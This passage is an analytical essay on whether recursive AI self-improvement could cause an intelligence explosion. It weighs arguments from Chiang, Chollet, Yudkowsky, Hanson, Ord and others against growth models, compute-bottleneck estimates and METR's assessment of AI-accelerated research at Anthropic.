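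People can't raise a person's IQ by 30 points, but they have made AI systems far more capable within a few years. As the Econlib participant argued, if researchers reach human-level AI, they will have done so through research that raises machine intelligence, and could then continue the same kind of research. There is therefore evidence that research can raise intelligence below the human level, though people have done most of that research so far.

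Chiang also considered a threshold. Perhaps only someone with an IQ of 300 could raise anybody's intelligence, and even they might raise others to 200 at most, so the gains would end there. Good's argument doesn't rule out such a plateau. But we can't learn from human history where a plateau would be, since nobody has reached the threshold.

A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for a machine, can improve itself, but only once. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs, and translates it with the old one. The new compiler itself runs slowly because the old one built it. If she then uses it to translate its own code, she gets a version that also runs fast. Doing so again just produces another copy. Yudkowsky agrees with Chiang about compilers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this single gain to buying one bond and never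 reinvesting the interest. Both think that a program's ability to work on itself isn't enough for an explosion, because the program must also find something new to improve each time.

Chiang doubts that a mind could understand itself well enough to make itself smarter. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still don't fully understand how it behaves. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. He allows that someone might improve a mind without understanding it, if it had "intelligence knobs" to turn, but he sees few good candidates for such knobs.

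Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year for a decade. Over the same period, researchers cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year, mostly through many small changes. They made these gains without understanding in any detail how the resulting systems think. Improving a mind may therefore be much easier than understanding it, at least when engineers can build a new version, test it and keep it if it does better.

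Finally, Chiang imagined an AI program as capable as an average programmer, running for a year at a hundred times human speed. If a human programmer writes a thousand lines of code a day, the program would write about 36 million in that year, not far short of the 45 million in Windows XP. Chiang argued that it still couldn't make the breakthrough needed to design a better AI, because innovation needs a large, varied community. He pointed out that James Watson and Francis Crick made none of the later major advances in DNA research. Only one person in several thousand earns a doctorate in physics, so he thought you might have to create several thousand human-level AIs to get one such physicist.

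AI systems now do some of the things that Chiang thought were distant. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which would take 500 days at Chiang's rate. They also cite an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so the work is no longer limited to writing code. The recruitment problem is also smaller for machines, because a developer with one capable AI physicist can copy it instead of training thousands more candidates. Chiang's point about variety is stronger, because a thousand copies of one physicist may all overlook the same idea.

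### Chollet: minds and their surroundings

In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argues that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than itself, since billions of people have lived and none has done it (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But hardly any of those people were trying, and none had a computer before the middle of the twentieth century, so there have been very few real attempts.

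Chollet's main argument is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain put into an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language properly. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. On this view, making a brain more powerful would do little to increase its intelligence if its surroundings stayed the same.

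In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that minds need experience, but not that they always need a great deal of it. Every child could hear speech, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without it. He argues that this doesn't show that the surroundings supply most of the ability, or that an AI would need thirty years of experience instead of three days. Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most possible problems are pure noise, while the real world has regularities. A coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again, for example, and a mind that can spot such regularities has an advantage almost everywhere.

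Chollet also argues that if intelligence mattered so much, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky replies that even the cleverest people have nearly the same brain as everyone else. Suppose a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have the full set, and their children would usually not inherit all ten. Evolution can therefore build complex new faculties only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Differences between people come from small variations in one design, so the careers of geniuses are poor evidence of what a different design could do.

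The computer scientist Boaz Barak, on his blog Windows on Theory, partly agrees with Chollet. He accepts that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone, and cites William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

### Civilization's own loop

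Chollet treats civilization as the self-improving system. People use books, mathematics and computers to make better books, mathematics and computers, and have done so for a long time without an explosion. He says the result has been "measurably linear" progress, and that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He attributes this to bottlenecks, since improving one part of a system turns another part into the limit. In an interview excerpted by AI Podcast Clips, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed up problem-solving, but says bottlenecks typically keep it from being explosive.

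Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, so at least one self-improving system has not grown linearly. He broadly agrees that recent science has progressed linearly, but blames badly run institutions. Barak thinks scientific progress has accelerated, because physicists use computer simulations and computer designers use quantum physics. He expects the acceleration to continue as people use their tools to build better ones.

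The three partly measure different things. Progress in physics has no unit, so calling it "linear" is a judgment about which discoveries were important. Economic output can be counted, and it has grown exponentially, but the number of researchers has grown too. If Chollet is right that progress in physics has been linear, it took several times as many physicists to keep the pace constant. That would be better evidence for strongly diminishing returns than his comparison with military empires or investments.

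His explanation about bottlenecks is convincing, but how much they limit progress depends on how much of the work can't be sped up. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast but they still had to wait for ordinary computers, progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast. That implies that about 2 per cent of their work would take as long as before. If it were 20 per cent, progress could never be more than five times as fast, however quickly they thought. The disagreement is about the size of this share. Sped-up researchers could reduce it by choosing smaller experiments, though some questions in AI seem to need large ones.

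Chollet concludes that future AIs will contribute to civilization's progress without being able to outdo it. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than people who had centuries of play to learn from. This shows that one system can overtake a civilization's work on at least one problem. But the rules of Go can be simulated perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of anything similar for general intelligence one of the likeliest practical barriers to self-improvement. If nobody can tell reliably whether a new system is better, self-improvement may stall or make the system worse.

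### What people could reinvest in

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky lists three things that no invention has ever let people improve: their brain size, the speed of their neurons and the basic algorithms those neurons carry out. Farming, science and computers all led to further discoveries, but they did not improve any of these three. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of recursive improvement, which helps show what people did achieve.

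| Form | What improves | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | The design of the mind | Natural selection | Better code, training methods and chips |
| Memetic | Knowledge and tools that save later effort | Teaching, books, instruments | Software, proofs, and text that helps train the next model |
| Cooperative | The division of labour | Trades, firms, universities | Groups of agents that share out the work |

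People have reinvested heavily in the memetic and cooperative forms. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming or hunting, even with every relevant book to hand. Someone else grew his food, and better farming allowed more people to become scientists. Intelligence, in the sense of collective capability, fed on itself in this way well enough to take humanity from stone tools to computers. The sceptic's fourth premise, that intelligence does not feed on itself, is therefore false for societies, and Yudkowsky's claim that the loop never closed holds only for the genetic form.

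For AI, all three forms are available, and the boundary between them is weaker. A mathematician's discoveries don't change her children's genes, and each child has to learn from the beginning, whereas a model's best work can become training material for its successor, which then starts with the skill built in. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from its own games, while its basic design stayed fixed. The cooperative form may be less of an advantage. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialization is often superficial.

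The strength of a feedback loop depends on how much of each gain goes into producing the next. Yudkowsky explains this with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. If he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest too, his income rises by $500 and then stays level. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his holding grows by 4 per cent a year and is worth about $700,000 after fifty years. He uses money to make money in both cases, but only in the second does a gain lead to further gains. Yudkowsky's test is to give the man some extra money and see whether his income keeps growing faster as a result.

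In a comment on the essay, Hanson objected that a loop in which each factor helps the next can still produce growth whose rate doesn't increase. The bondholder's money, for example, grows exponentially, but at a constant 4 per cent a year.

### The 36-month series

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a strong loop applies the same idea to computer chips. Suppose that with human researchers, computing speed doubles every 18 months. Now suppose the researchers are themselves programs, running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months as before. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of work takes them 9 months on the calendar. After that they are four times as fast and need 4.5 months. The total is

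18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before month 36. The tenth takes about a day, and infinitely many would fit before then.

If the researchers benefit from every small gain in speed at once, the limit comes sooner. Let s be computing speed, with s = 1 at the start. Speed grows at a rate of (ln 2)/18 per month of research time, and research time passes s times as fast as calendar time, so

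ds/dt = (ln 2/18) s × s = 0.0385 s²

The growth exponent is 2, as in Kremer's model of population, and s becomes infinite after 1/0.0385 = 26 months.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic". He offers it to show how much difference it makes to run researchers on their own products. It also leaves out what he considers the most important part, which is making minds better and not merely faster. The series rests on several assumptions:

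- Everything speeds up along with the researchers. Yudkowsky supposes that robots, factories and even the customers who pay for the chips keep pace.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of research.
- The researchers move onto each new generation of chips immediately.
- Chips never reach a physical limit.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | First four doublings (months) | Outcome |
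|---|---|---|
| Original series | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| Each doubling takes 14% more research than the last | 18, 10.3, 5.9, 3.4 | Infinite speed after 42 months |
| Three of the 18 months are factory work that can't speed up | 18, 10.5, 6.8, 4.9 | One doubling every three months |
| Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last | 18, 18, 18, 18 | One doubling every 18 months |

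The figure of 14 per cent comes from the 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers between the early 1970s and 2014, assuming that better computers gave them no help. A rise in difficulty of that size hardly delays the explosion, but a fixed delay of three months in each doubling prevents it. Chip speed would still double every three months, which is six times as often as before. In reality, chips would reach a physical limit long before infinite speed. Yudkowsky accepts this, and points out that even a long pause in research would be short on the calendar. If researchers running 64 times as fast were stuck for ten years of their own time, less than two months would pass for everyone else.

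### Chip designers and their computers

Moore's law may already have contained a feedback loop, because chip designers use the chips they design. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, raises this objection to treating Moore's law as the output of constant researchers. The engineers' DNA may have stayed the same, but their education, software and networks improved enormously, and these accounted for much of the progress. The steady doubling every 18 months therefore came from researchers whose tools improved every year.

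Yudkowsky had answered a version of this in 2008 by applying his test to Intel's engineers. He expected each doubling under Moore's law to take perhaps 19 months instead of 18 if they had to use computers from 1998, and perhaps 17 if they received sealed computers from 2018. If the engineers themselves ran on chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast. He concluded that using computers is very different from running on them.

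A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed with Yudkowsky's estimate. Engineers find the slowest paths through a chip by simulating its physics, and more computing power makes the simulation better. The commenter thought that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete design cycles hundreds of times as fast. Making transistors smaller relied more on laboratory experiments, and there he cautiously assumed no speedup. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how much chip makers depended on simulating physics.

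If the commenter is right, chip design contained a strong loop for decades and still produced only steady progress, as Hanson said in 1998. Design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times as complex, so the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. The 14 per cent in the table would then be too low, because researchers had far better computers as well as growing numbers. But the loop did not include the laboratory work that largely determined how small transistors could get. Chips are therefore good evidence that a partly closed loop can run for decades without accelerating, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every step sped up.

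### Extrapolating trends or modelling their causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about what kind of evidence to use. As early as September 1998, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky could base his conclusions on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the system himself and was explaining how he thought it would work. Hanson also complained that merely mentioning feedback didn't establish sudden and sustained acceleration.

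Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view. To predict when you will finish your Christmas shopping, it's better to ask when you finished last year than to plan the trips in detail, because detailed plans make people too optimistic. For AI, this means looking at how growth sped up in the past, such as with the move to farming, and expecting the next change to be similar. Hanson adds that new theories are far too easy to invent, so we should trust those that have already worked on familiar matters.

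Yudkowsky appeals to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Unemployment in the United States had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, but economists had observed this while the central bank was trying to hold inflation down. The relationship depended on what people expected, and it shifted when the bank let prices rise to reduce unemployment, because workers and firms came to expect inflation and allowed for it. Lucas concluded that economists should predict the effects of a new policy by modeling the causes behind a trend, not just extending it.

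Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law showed the same steady trend continuing after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to design as fast as their designers got smarter. This is the last row of the table, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. It could be true, but there is no obvious reason why difficulty should start rising exactly that fast just when machines take over the research.

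The Lucas critique is right that a trend produced by human researchers needn't hold for machine researchers. Another weakness of the outside view is that people choose different past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. These weaknesses don't make Yudkowsky's own model reliable. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that quantities nobody can observe directly leave plenty of room for error. One such quantity is the difficulty of the next improvement in AI.

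The best compromise is to model the causes but require the model to reproduce the past. A model of self-improving AI should explain why a chip industry with ever better computers and 18 times as many researchers progressed only at a steady pace, and why a chimpanzee can't do a quarter of a physicist's work. Hanson's extrapolations have trouble explaining the chimpanzee, and Yudkowsky's series has trouble explaining the chip industry.

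### What constancy proves

Individual ability could have stayed constant because people could not alter their own brains, or because they could but gained little from it. To tell which, we need to know how often people tried to improve a healthy brain, and with what tools.

Humans have hardly begun trying to improve their own brains. Anatomists established only in the late nineteenth century that the brain consists of separate nerve cells. About five human generations have passed since then, compared with some 400 since farming began. Even if somebody had found a way to improve a child's brain in 1900, it would have taken more than twenty years to learn whether the child became a better scientist, and twenty more to test the next improvement. Sceptics treat ten thousand years of history as a test of whether intelligence can improve itself, but for nearly all of that time nobody was trying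 to improve the brain.

Where people have had some ability to raise intelligence, the results favour sceptics of an intelligence explosion. Schooling, nutrition and the removal of lead raised test scores, but the gains did not accelerate, and in some rich countries they have stopped. This suggests that these methods have limited returns. They help a brain reach its normal potential, so the gains were always likely to run out. These results therefore offer little guidance on what would happen if an engineer could double the number of neurons or change how they learn.

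Human intelligence has therefore barely changed mostly because people couldn't alter their own brains, but this doesn't show that they would have gained much if they could. People did use knowledge, tools and cooperation to develop better ones, which shows that gains can compound for a very long time, but also that the increasing difficulty of further progress can offset most of them. Engineers can alter AI systems and measure how much research each further improvement takes. Those measurements are much better evidence about returns than anything in the history of the human brain.

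## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

When economists apply the idea-production equation to human research, they assume that discoveries don't make researchers more capable, though the number of researchers may grow. In AI research, discoveries can improve the AI systems doing the research. If a laboratory halves the computing power that a model needs for a task, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips and have them all look for the next improvement. The extra copies do more research, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Growth speeds up or fades depending on which effect is larger.

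### AI labour in the equation

The equation is dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, λ the duplication exponent and β the depletion exponent. To adapt the equation to AI, forecasters let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. The supply of AI labour is then

L = CA

where C is the computing power available to run AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

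dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays the same, this has the form dA/dt = kA^r, and the growth exponent is

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, and research output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. If β is 0.4, each further percentage gain takes 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as much research as before. Output has risen more than difficulty, so the growth rate rises by 15 per cent. If β is 0.8, difficulty rises by a factor of 1.74 and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent. The table shows both cases from a starting pace of one doubling a year, with exponential growth for comparison.

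| Year | β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) | Exponential (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 57 | 16 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| 7 | 44 million | 128 | 30 |

With β at 0.4, the first four doublings take 11.2, 9.8, 8.5 and 7.4 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.2 years. With β at 0.8, they take 12.9, 14.8, 17.0 and 19.5 months, but efficiency still rises 30-fold in seven years. The forecast by Chan and colleagues, in which each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, would require λ to exceed β by about 0.4.

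Many papers on AI use the letter r for something else. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This returns ratio equals λ divided by β in the equation here. In the two cases above it is 1.5 and 0.75, while the growth exponents are 1.2 and 0.8. Both measures are above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but an r of 1.5 means different things in different papers. By the same formula, the rough figures for Moore's law give chips a returns ratio of 5.

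### Growth without a vertical line

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. Some limit would stop its growth first, as food supply limits a growing population, though the equation might still describe progress well over many orders of magnitude. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he shows that the vertical line, where efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time, also depends on features of the equation that real AI research probably lacks.

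One of these is the power law. Suppose instead that each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the research community's size. Then dA/dt = kA log A. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it remains finite at every date. With k = 1 and a starting value of 2, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four.

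That formula is a special case, and Ord is more concerned with a second feature, which is that the equation lets every tiny gain contribute to further progress immediately. A laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help build the next. If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however big the gains are. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero.

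The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough. If the rounds take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit. The size of the gains hardly matters. In one of Ord's examples, a system multiplies its capability A by 2^A every round, but the nth round takes 1/n units of time, so capability stays finite at every date. In another, the system adds only 1/n in the nth round, but that round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date. The 36-month series of chip doublings reached infinity because each round took half as long as the one before.

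Generation times seem unlikely to shrink to nothing. Ord lists self-improvement loops that range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, through months for a better way of training models, to seconds for rewriting the software around a finished model. The short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon stop producing gains if the long loops made no progress. He thinks a likely course is exponential growth at human speed, then faster-than-exponential growth while AI shortens the loops, then exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

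Even a fixed generation time could be much shorter than a human generation, which takes about 25 years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The gap between models is shorter than the generation time, because a model finished in September can hardly have done much of the work on one finished in October. But if a full round took six months, fifty rounds would fit into one human generation, and 400 rounds, as many as there have been human generations since farming began, would take 200 years. If each round raised capability by only 10 per cent, fifty rounds would multiply it by 117. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, laboratories would make a decade of progress every year with no explosion in the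 mathematical sense.

### Efficiency and intelligence

The A in L = CA measures how efficiently AI does its work. A model based on this equation describes a workforce that grows in size but not in quality, and Ord suggests calling the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But there is no agreed scale for intelligence, so the process Good described still lacks a model of its own.

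The difference matters if quantity can't replace quality. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, points out that under the usual equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he finds this implausible and builds a model that separates efficiency from capability. Ord has a related worry about training. Much recent progress has come from having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. A system could become extremely efficient on such problems and still level off in work where nobody can score the results reliably.

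### Thorstad's objections and Felten's logarithm

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against the growth assumptions. He points out that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far ahead of people, not just a burst of fast progress, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He thinks most of the evidence points the other way, because good ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and chips, energy and money are limited. He also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it, since decades of exponential growth in computing power have brought roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

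The objections about ideas and resources are serious but don't rule out an explosion. In the equation, β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β. Limits on energy and chips determine where growth ends, but growth that stopped at a thousand times today's level would still count as an explosion. Slow parts of the process are a bigger problem because they keep the generation time from shrinking, though how much they matter depends on how slow they are. The claim about chess and weather forecasting is the most fundamental objection, because if it also holds for designing AI, the equation shouldn't use a power of A.

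The computer scientist Edward Felten worked out what would follow, in January 2018, on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy. For more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line while computing power and the quality of the software both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, a machine's performance as a designer rises with the logarithm of its intelligence:

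dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is the time elapsed, which is barely faster than a straight line. Suppose a machine starts at I = 2 and improves by log₂ I units a year, so at first it gains 1 unit a year. After about 125 years it reaches 1,024 and gains 10 units a year. It is then 512 times as intelligent but only ten times as good at design. With the same starting intelligence and initial rate of gain, it would reach 1,024 in 25 years if the growth exponent were 0.8, and in 12.5 years if growth were exponential.

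Felten accepts that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds it very plausible, based on his work on how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He concludes that people who expect an explosion have to explain why design would be different. They can reply that his logarithm may come from how chess strength is measured. Chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure chess programs have improved exponentially. Self-improvement depends on how much more progress a better designer makes in a month, and a chess rating is a poor measure of that. Estimates of the returns to AI software research, which measure how much efficiency extra researchers produce, are far higher than a logarithmic relationship would give. These estimates concern more researchers, while Felten's formula concerns more intelligent ones, so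 they don't refute him. But they do show that cheaper AI labour could greatly speed up further AI progress even if greater intelligence did not.

### Whether computing power sets the limit

Testing an idea in AI often means training a model, so automated research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers. If there are too few chips for experiments, millions of AI researchers may have to wait for results.

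In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If a laboratory where researchers and computing power start out equally important gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips, its research effort becomes about 30 times as large when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it.

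Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for self-improvement with fixed computing power. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, so that every idea makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

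Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which suggested that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. But the newest models also grew, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the newest model to be informative. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

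The same data therefore support opposite answers, and they are weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include people who do no research.

Believers in an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, plan each test more carefully, and learn from small models what would happen in large ones. This helps less than it seems to if large experiments are indispensable. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed talent for learning from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at it. Believers also reply that computing power need not stay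 fixed. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), software is only one of several possible feedback loops, since AI could also design better chips and help produce more of them. That would lift the limit, but factories take years to build, so the generation time would be far longer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that experts disagree sharply about this and call for direct tests.

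### Estimates from past trends

In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, to each outpace the rising difficulty of research. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks are complements, so no amount of work on one makes up for neglecting another. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

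For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance by the rate at which laboratories add staff. Efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, which gives a returns ratio of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of the software tasks that the best models complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46 per cent of the growth to better software. From the lengths of the tasks in the test, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The ratio for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

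Because all six inputs are uncertain, he drew their values at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency alone prevented an explosion in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both fell short in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, as it had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws. The result also depends on a small margin, since cutting the efficiency ratio by about 6 per cent would bring it down to the threshold.

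Earlier estimates of the returns ratio, which Tadepalli collects, are scattered around the same threshold:

| Area of research | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion. In the model, AI also never takes over research completely, and superhuman judgement about what to study counts only as a gain in efficiency. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look more likely than it may be, while the other two simplifications probably make it look less likely.

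Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered some evidence about it on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing) has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. Anyone who overestimates the computing behind a model will attribute to chips some gains that came from software. Tadepalli's rate of efficiency progress may therefore be too low, but Kaplan's account doesn't give a corrected number, because Tadepalli's rate rests largely on open models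 and earlier years. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with the view that experiments will be in short supply.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at spending instead, as Noah Smith reports on his blog Noahpinion. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last, and their economic model indicated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They take this as a reason to think an explosion less likely, but it is only a weak reason, because it shows that β is above zero and the question is whether β is above λ.

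The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay published on Noahpinion in September 2026, he argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. He cites diminishing returns and OpenAI's figures for its own research. Without human help, its models succeeded on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They managed an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. Extrapolation from a standard set of coding tests gives about four hours for one of the company's models, 16 times as long.

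Even with an 86 per cent success rate, failures add up quickly when tasks depend on each other. An eight-hour day contains 32 tasks of 15 minutes, and if any failure ruined the day's work, fewer than one day in a hundred would succeed. This calculation overstates the problem because real systems can check their work and try again, but it explains why Naam thinks fully independent research is a long way off. He also notes that Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of its research and development tasks but completed none entirely on their own. This is compatible with the 26 per cent that Chan and colleagues cite, because their figure covers work done under high-level human supervision.

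### What has happened inside the companies

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied unpublished data on test results, computing power and the use of AI.

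The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI capability. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR settled on a factor of about two and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index might exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

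METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2, so progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR based this judgement on data it had seen, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and he agreed that AI was speeding up research, by an amount that is hard to determine.

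Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, mentions in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that critics blamed the redactions for a lack of rigour and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's statement addresses this only for the computing used for training. Extra chips for experiments, or for running AI assistants, could still have contributed to the speed-up. L = CA with C held fixed does not describe a loop that needs more and more chips to keep going.

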